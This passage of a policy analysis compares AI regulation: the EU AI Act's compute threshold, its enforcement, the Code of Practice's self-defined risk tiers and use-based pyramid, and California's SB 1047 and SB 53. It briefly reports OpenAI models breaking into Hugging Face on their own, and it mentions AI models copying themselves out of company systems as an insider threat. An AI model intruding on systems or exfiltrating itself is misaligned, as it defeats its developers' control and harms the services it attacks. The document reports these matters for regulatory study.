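*Recital 111* of the Act calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to do so, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, among them the Digital Omnibus, which changed other parts of the Act. The threshold in that text is still 10^25, and there is no sign that a delegated act has changed it since.

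The Joint Research Centre has published proposals from outside experts without endorsing them. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 covers too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Developers would find a threshold tied to other companies' runs hard to predict, as they would Hooker's yearly threshold.

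Erben and colleagues also explain why it is disputed whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is an argument for lowering it. The argument for raising it grows stronger as society learns to cope with a given capability and as the regulator runs short of people to examine models. The choice depends on whether the EU wants early warning of what the newest models can do or oversight of every model that has reached a certain level of capability. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which fits the first aim better. On that reading, a threshold of 10^26 is closer to the Act's definition, provided the Commission is willing to designate systemic-risk models that fall below it.

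A second proposal would measure capability directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests giving each model a set of benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many related scores into a few underlying measures, would set each benchmark's weight. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reached that of a reference model. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration and leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator. A model that did badly on one test would not have to take the rest, which would save effort.

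This approach would catch efficient small models that a compute threshold misses, and the regulator could move the threshold by picking a new reference model. But it has the usual drawbacks of testing, and benchmarks become outdated quickly, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the set every six months. One test on their list, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value in OpenAI's view by February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, as Epoch AI reported that September in *SWE-bench Verified*.

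A third study would make the number of users a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This change would give more weight to the criterion that negotiators moved into Annex XIII in 2023.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

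The Commission began by requesting information from providers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office is thus already treating the two layers differently, though Mätzler does not name the recipients or the models they had notified. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies whose models the general-purpose rules cover, but did not say which layer applies to each.

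So far, the EU has used its stronger powers mainly as a warning. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 11 September, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

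Staffing limits how far the Commission can go beyond the compute threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. They would have to test models, judge rebuttals and build the case for any designation below 10^25. They also have to wait for some older models, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

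## The EU Code of Practice and developer-defined risk tiers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it doesn't set a level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, leaves that decision largely to the companies that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter covers every model the Act classifies as having systemic risk, most of which qualify under the 10^25 presumption. Each company defines its own systemic risk tiers and decides which safeguards each tier requires. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into ten commitments.

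### The framework

The central document is the Safety and Security Framework, in which a company explains how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of this kind, but the Code prescribes what the document must contain. The company has to describe and justify its tiers and outline the safeguards it would need at each one. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It also has to disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

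The framework must be ready within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. That notification can come before pre-training begins, so a company may have to define its tiers before it has any test results. This makes it harder to set the tiers to suit a finished model. The Code does not forbid moving a tier upwards later, but the company would have to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version of the framework within five business days.

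### Identifying and analysing risks

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, starting from five broad types that include risks to public health and to fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise after a dispute over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers, and notes that the list of four barely touches fundamental rights. The list matters because a signatory must define tiers for the four risks on it, but can use other criteria for the rest if tiers do not suit them.

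For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. If a company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

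*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists "quantitative risk indicators" among the Code's requirements, but the Code lets a company express its risk estimate either as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". The same paper says the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system, and the rules on tiers support this criticism.

### Tiers and the decision to proceed

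Under the Code, systemic risk tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", though a company may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must also be "measurable" and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached" by the model.

The Code therefore allows a company to define a single tier for a given risk while its model is still below that tier. Once a model reaches it, the company has to define another tier above it. If OpenAI used its own two levels unchanged as its tiers under the Code, it would need to add a third for cybersecurity, where its model Astra has already reached the upper one.

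The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk and gives no figure.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The rule therefore covers training and internal use as well as release. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before proceeding, if necessary by withholding the model, restricting access to it or recalling it. The signatory must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning.

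### Safeguards and the model report

The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users. The Code does not assign any of them to a particular tier. The company chooses which safeguards to use, provided that they hold up against people trying to break them.

The Code is more specific about theft, requiring a company to protect its models at least against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The minimum does not include state hackers, but a company must also protect against any other attackers it expects. The company can phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable.

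The company sets out its reasoning in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model is released. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would invalidate the argument. It must also include the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Once it has filed the report, the company does not need approval to release the model.

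### An example with two tiers for cyberattacks

Suppose a company defines two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches Tier 1 if it succeeds in at least half of a set of simulated attacks on ordinary business networks, and Tier 2 if it succeeds in at least half of a harder set on well-defended infrastructure. The company's new model succeeds in 70 per cent of the easier attacks and 30 per cent of the harder ones.

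The model has reached Tier 1 but not Tier 2, so Tier 2 meets the requirement for an unreached tier. Reaching Tier 1 does not by itself prevent release, but the company must apply the safeguards its framework lists for that tier. These might be filters that stop the model from writing attack code and identity checks for security professionals who need an exemption. The company must test whether the safeguards withstand attack, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

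The safety margin could change the result. Suppose outside evaluators with better tools raise the score on the harder attacks to 38 per cent, and the company expects another 8 points once users let the model reason for longer. The total would be 46 per cent, four points below Tier 2. If the framework requires a gap of at least five points, the company must treat the model as Tier 2 and either apply the stronger safeguards or hold it back. If the framework requires only three points, the company can release it with the Tier 1 safeguards. The Code does not specify the right gap, but the company must justify its choice in the Model Report.

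If a later update takes the model past Tier 2, the company must complete a new assessment before releasing the update, and it must define a Tier 3. This covers improvements that a compute threshold misses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that rules based on the scale of pre-training would become less effective as developers turned to reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering. The Code lists an increase in such compute among the reasons to update a Model Report, but this helps only with models that the Act already places in the upper layer.

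### Lighter duties

Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, can put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. They can also make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger company would normally need a committee. They still have to define risk tiers and hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

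A second kind of relief applies to models that a company can treat as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially raise the risk. The company assesses each risk separately, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The company can skip outside evaluation for any risk where the model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the six-monthly updates stop too.

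The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment process. But a model released before July 2025 also qualifies if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This spares companies from retesting old products, but it also lets some models serve as safety benchmarks without having gone through that process. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment steps it skipped.

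The Code also relaxes its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The Code itself sets the tiers for incident reports. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

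### Signatories and legal effect

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of demonstrating compliance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

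The Code states that it is a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act and that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. This matches the final Act, which dropped the presumption of conformity that the November 2023 draft had attached to approved codes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) both state, however, that companies that follow the Code benefit from such a presumption.

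The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects companies that have not signed the Code to comply with its three chapters in another way. If the office maintains that position, it will also judge Meta against the Code, though Meta could propose different methods for meeting it.

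### Whether developers mark their own work

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies justify criteria they set themselves and decide how much justification to give. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. She finds this choice defensible, but points out that nothing distinguished it from a purely technical one. Counting refusals as failures might put the same model in a lower tier under the Code.

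Developers define their own risk tiers, but the AI Office can find their frameworks inadequate. The Code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art" and tiers to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company's own judgement on either is not final. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could enforce Article 55 against a company that had carried out every measure. The Office also receives the unredacted frameworks of all the signatories concerned, so it can see when one company's tiers are much more lenient than another's.

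That comparison is less useful if all the companies are lenient. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as best, which lets the industry set part of its own standard. The "state of the art" has to go beyond best practice, so outside research can raise the standard, but existing frameworks give the AI Office a low starting point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the scores were low. The study calls its criteria aspirational, so a low score does not show a breach of the law.

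A developer can fill in every heading and still have an inadequate framework. METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on risk tiers, but warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

The Code adds some checks inside the company. It presumes that responsibilities are clear enough if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that this division of responsibilities most needed clarification, and supplies a checklist. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

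The AI Office can reject a framework, but this power appears to be untested. Its known enforcement steps up to early December 2026 were mostly questions, including the formal requests of August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler. Its evaluation unit is small, so it will struggle to check every tier and margin in depth. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would give the office better access to the evidence.

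Martino Lena argues that officials with access also need to know which judgements to look for. She wants the next version of the Code to include a public list of the points at which companies make these judgements, so that the AI Office can compare their answers. The list would have exposed the decision about Astra's refusals, and it would make an unusually small safety margin easier to spot. She does not want regulators to set the standards, since she thinks the technology moves too fast. The AI Office would therefore still have to argue, company by company, that a particular tier or margin was not "appropriate".

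## The EU risk pyramid for uses of AI

The Code of Practice lets developers define tiers for their own models, but the EU legislature itself defined the tiers for products built with AI, mostly as lists of uses. Because these tiers don't depend on training compute, a small program that ranks job applicants can be subject to heavier duties than a chatbot running on one of the world's largest models.

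The Commission usually draws these use tiers as a pyramid with four levels, and the high-risk level has two entrances.

| Use tier | Source in the Act | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Article 5 | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | February 2025 (ninth ban: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk, listed uses | Article 6(2), Annex III | Ranking job applicants | Full set of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
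| High-risk, regulated products | Article 6(1), Annex I | AI in robot-assisted surgery | High-risk duties, alongside product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Article 50 | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure | 2 August 2026, with a later date for some older systems |
| Everything else | None | Spam filters | No duties specific to the tier | Not applicable |

### What each tier contains

The Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime. Only some of the bans depend on harm, as the marked-up statute in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Manipulating people is illegal only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet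 to build a recognition database is illegal even if it harms no one.

The ninth ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Its test for providers is closer to product safety law. A provider breaks the law, even without intending such output, if it is a foreseeable, reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

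Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if it matches a listed use, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan.

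High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties. Public bodies and certain other deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Uuk reported that in November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on a template for that assessment.

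Article 50 imposes much lighter obligations. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and providers of systems that generate images, sound or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Below this level, the Act imposes almost no obligations apart from a general duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI.

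The pyramid is slightly misleading because a system can be on two levels at once. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in offices and schools except for medical or safety reasons, and generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Where it is legal, the deployer normally also has to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

### The exemption and the profiling exception

Lawmakers worried that Annex III would cover trivial software, so Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. A system can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without displacing proper human review, or doing preparatory work for an assessment that someone else will make.

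The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw some fine distinctions between exempt and high-risk uses. If a recruiter gives an AI tool a list of tasks and required qualifications and the tool writes the job description, the tool is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk because those choices affect who can get the job.

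Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must record their reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and show that record to national authorities on request. An authority can overrule a provider and can fine one that misclassified a system to escape the rules. Having a person approve each output doesn't by itself change the classification.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Customs software that assesses the risk of a shipment from its route and contents does not profile anyone. Software that looks for odd patterns in past hiring decisions would normally be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters who made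 them. Since most of Annex III concerns decisions about people, the exemption is mainly useful for clerical software.

### Whether the tiers measure risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing €10,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of €100. But a provider doesn't have to estimate either quantity to classify a system under Annex III. It checks whether the intended use is on the list, whether one of the four conditions applies, and whether the system profiles people.

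In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether a system poses a significant risk beyond the four conditions for leaving the high-risk tier. A harmless system therefore stays in the tier if it meets none of them, while one that meets a condition can leave even if some risk remains.

Probability and severity matter again after classification. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify, estimate and reduce the system's risks, and to test it against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act therefore requires a proper risk assessment, but only from companies whose systems are already on its high-risk lists.

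Legal scholars have criticised this order of operations since the first draft. In *Between Risk Management and Proportionality*, Tobias Mahler (2022) distinguishes risk management, which means finding and treating the dangers of a particular system, from proportionality, which means not regulating more than necessary. The Commission's proposal had conflated the two, and its tiers mostly serve proportionality. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers (2024) objects that the final Act relies on categories fixed in advance on too little evidence, does not really classify systems case by case, and does not properly weigh risks against benefits.

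The complaint about benefits is mostly right. Under Article 7, benefits are one of eleven criteria that the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III or removing one. But a provider cannot rely on them, so hiring software is high-risk even if it makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters it replaces. I would worry about this more if high-risk meant illegal. Instead, the omission raises the cost of a useful system, which matters in practice if it keeps the system off the market.

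*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative that borrows from climate science, where researchers break risk down into the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how well society can respond. An assessor would apply these factors to a specific scenario and then weigh the competing rights and interests, so two systems listed under the same item in Annex III could end up in different tiers.

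Assessing the risk of each system individually would be more accurate if the assessments were honest and competent, but it is difficult to choose who should make them. A provider judging its own system has an incentive to find the risk low. Errors would also take time to come to light, because a rejected job applicant, for example, usually cannot know that software was responsible. National authorities could make the assessments instead, but they would need to examine every system that a provider wanted to sell.

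Fixed lists avoid much of that work. A company can check whether its product is listed before building it, and the answer should be the same across the EU. Many of the harms in Annex III are also violations of rights, such as discrimination or an unfair asylum decision, and it is unclear how to weigh them against physical injuries. A legislature can decide that certain decisions about people deserve safeguards without quantifying the harm. This is a reasonable justification for lists, but it differs from the one that the term "risk-based" implies.

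Defenders add that the Commission can amend the lists without new legislation and must review Annex III every year. But the Commission can add uses only within the existing eight areas, and only if they are at least as risky as uses already on the list. Adding a ninth area would require a new law, as did the ninth ban, which the Parliament and the Council added through the Digital Omnibus.

### Sorting real systems

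How much certainty the lists give is partly an empirical question. In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 systems used in company departments such as human resources, marketing and production.

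appliedAI judged 18 per cent of the systems high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk. One system appeared to fall under a ban. appliedAI could not tell whether the remaining 40 per cent were high-risk. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18 and 58 per cent, and even the lower figure was above the Commission's range.

The sample did not represent the whole market, so it can't refute the Commission's estimate. The 40 per cent of systems whose classification was unclear are the more serious finding, because a fixed list is supposed to provide certainty. Employment and critical infrastructure were among the areas where classification was difficult. A company that knows its system is high-risk can budget for the duties, but one that can't tell may overspend on compliance or risk breaching the rules.

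The study predates the final wording of Article 6(3), which exempts some listed systems. The Commission has since published draft guidelines that sort dozens of examples into high-risk systems, systems outside the list and systems that qualify for the exemption. Under the draft, tools that organise CVs in a searchable database or schedule interviews are exempt, while a tool that scores applicants' answers is high-risk.

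The guidelines probably settle many of appliedAI's unclear cases, though they draw some odd distinctions. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the high-risk list if the jobseeker runs it, but software that does much the same for an employment agency is high-risk. The European Commission's reason is that, in the second case, an institution decides which jobs a person gets to see. Article 6(5) required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May. The part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages.

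These guidelines, like the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, are not binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expects authorities to use them as a starting point anyway, so a provider that disagrees will need a well-documented argument. It reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### A CV screener and a medical chatbot

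A tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 is high-risk because Annex III lists the filtering of job applications. It uses personal data to evaluate people, which is profiling, so no exemption is available. This holds even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

A general chatbot that millions of people ask about chest pains and drug doses is not necessarily high-risk. Annex III covers health only in specific settings, such as emergency triage and health insurance, and not a patient's questions at home. The Annex I route depends on medical device law, which applies according to the purpose the manufacturer gives the product. A chatbot sold for diagnosis is a medical device, and it is high-risk because software of that kind normally needs an outside assessment. A company that sells a general assistant and consistently says it is not for diagnosis will usually have only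 the Article 50 duty to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, even though its product might give the same patient identical advice.

Some invented figures show how little a system's tier has to do with its expected harm. Suppose the CV tool handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly eliminates 1 per cent of them, while the general chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a year and one answer in 10,000 leads to a serious injury. Each system then harms 1,000 people a year, but most people would consider a serious injury worse than a lost interview. On probability and severity alone, the chatbot is worse, yet it is in the lower tier.

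A fuller comparison would include the people whom the chatbot sent to hospital in time, which might reverse the result. The chatbot's users also chose to ask it, while the applicants probably had no say in how the employer read their CVs. Article 7 includes this kind of dependence among its criteria. The Act's ranking of the two is therefore defensible, but more because of differences in power and choice than because of the amount of harm.

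Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. Read literally, this could make an ordinary chatbot high-risk because an employer might use it to screen CVs. Providers can avoid this by clearly excluding such uses in all their materials, which will be awkward for companies that sell their products mainly on versatility.

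### When a general-purpose model goes into a high-risk system

The model rules and the use tiers apply at the same time, often to different companies. Suppose a software firm builds the CV screener on a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer has the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including those for systemic risk. The software firm, as the provider of a high-risk system, must meet the requirements for that tier. The employer, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it.

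Neither classification affects the other. The model would still be presumed to pose systemic risk under Article 51 if its customers used it only to write poems.

A company can also move between these roles by changing what a product is for. If the employer takes a chatbot whose provider has properly excluded recruitment and sets it up to rank applicants, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. Splitting the work among several programs does not avoid this, because the European Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system, including AI agents that work together.

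The weak point in the arrangement is that the software firm has to answer for the screener's accuracy and bias, even though much of the screener's behaviour comes from training data the firm has never seen. Article 53 requires the model's developer to supply information that will help the firm decide what to test, but that information does not let the firm inspect or correct the training data.

The AI Office oversees models, and national market surveillance authorities oversee most systems. The AI Office can also supervise a system when the same provider developed both the system and its model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the office among the Digital Omnibus's changes.

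### The Digital Omnibus and the position in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin six days later. The Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements, so standards are the easiest way to turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

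Most of the other changes to the high-risk tier adjust its boundaries. Software that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sector-specific law governs, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, so a factory robot's AI will mainly have to satisfy machinery rules. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that companies do not have to meet the same requirement twice.

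The Omnibus kept the eight areas, the four conditions and the profiling exception. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks this was a missed opportunity. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is right that the method of classification did not change. But no company has yet had to comply with the duties, so it is hard to judge whether they are excessive.

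As of early December 2026, the bans and most of the transparency duties are in force, and the first deadline for the high-risk tier is a year away. Authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August, although the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement in practice depends on each country having set up its authority. Systems already on the market when the 2027 and 2028 deadlines arrive will stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

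### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also combines a compute threshold with a category of uses. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, may have to assess and reduce risks over the system's life and monitor for incidents. These duties apply only if the system also meets further conditions in the implementing decree. Separately, operators of "high-impact" AI must manage risks, explain results where possible, protect users and provide human oversight.

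The Korean Act's high-impact category covers areas much like those in Annex III, including energy, health care, hiring and loans, but a system qualifies only if it could also significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. An operator must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. The classification therefore includes some of the case-by-case judgement that Ebers wants. Unlike the EU's rules, the Korean Act has no tier of banned practices, and its fines are much lower. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, compared with up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's high-risk rules.

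## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two main attempts to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047 and SB 53, both set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The bills differ in what they require of companies above the threshold, and SB 53 also splits those companies into two tiers by revenue.

### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

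State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version, which defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and whose training operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered any model that a company made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. By the time of the veto, fine-tuned models also had to meet a $10 million cost threshold, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

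Because of the cost condition, the effective compute threshold would have risen as chips improved, without anyone amending the law. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and at half that price, at about 2.9 × 10^26. Under the June text, a new state body could change the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million.

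SB 1047 set a single threshold with two conditions, and the same duties applied to every covered model. Before training, a developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit.

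The bill also covered owners of large computing clusters, using the Biden order's definition of a cluster. It required more than disclosure. Owners had to check whether big customers were training a covered model and be able to cut them off.

The committee said that the bill did not create a licensing regime, which is fair, since a developer judged its own model and needed no permission to release it. The committee's claim that none of this was onerous is harder to accept. Before training a model, a developer had to promise that it would be reasonably safe, and the fine for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the model's training cost.

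Bustamante reports that Wiener narrowed the bill in August on the industry's advice, removing the proposed Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

### Newsom's objections

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a threshold covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the threshold ignored whether a customer used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for the most basic functions.

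The second complaint resembles the reasoning behind the EU's use tiers, and it fits some harms much better than others. Whether hiring software does harm depends on how the employer uses it, so regulating the use makes sense. But SB 1047 was about weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. A criminal may get help with a weapon or cyberattack from the same general model that other people use to draft emails, even if no one has deployed it in a high-risk setting.

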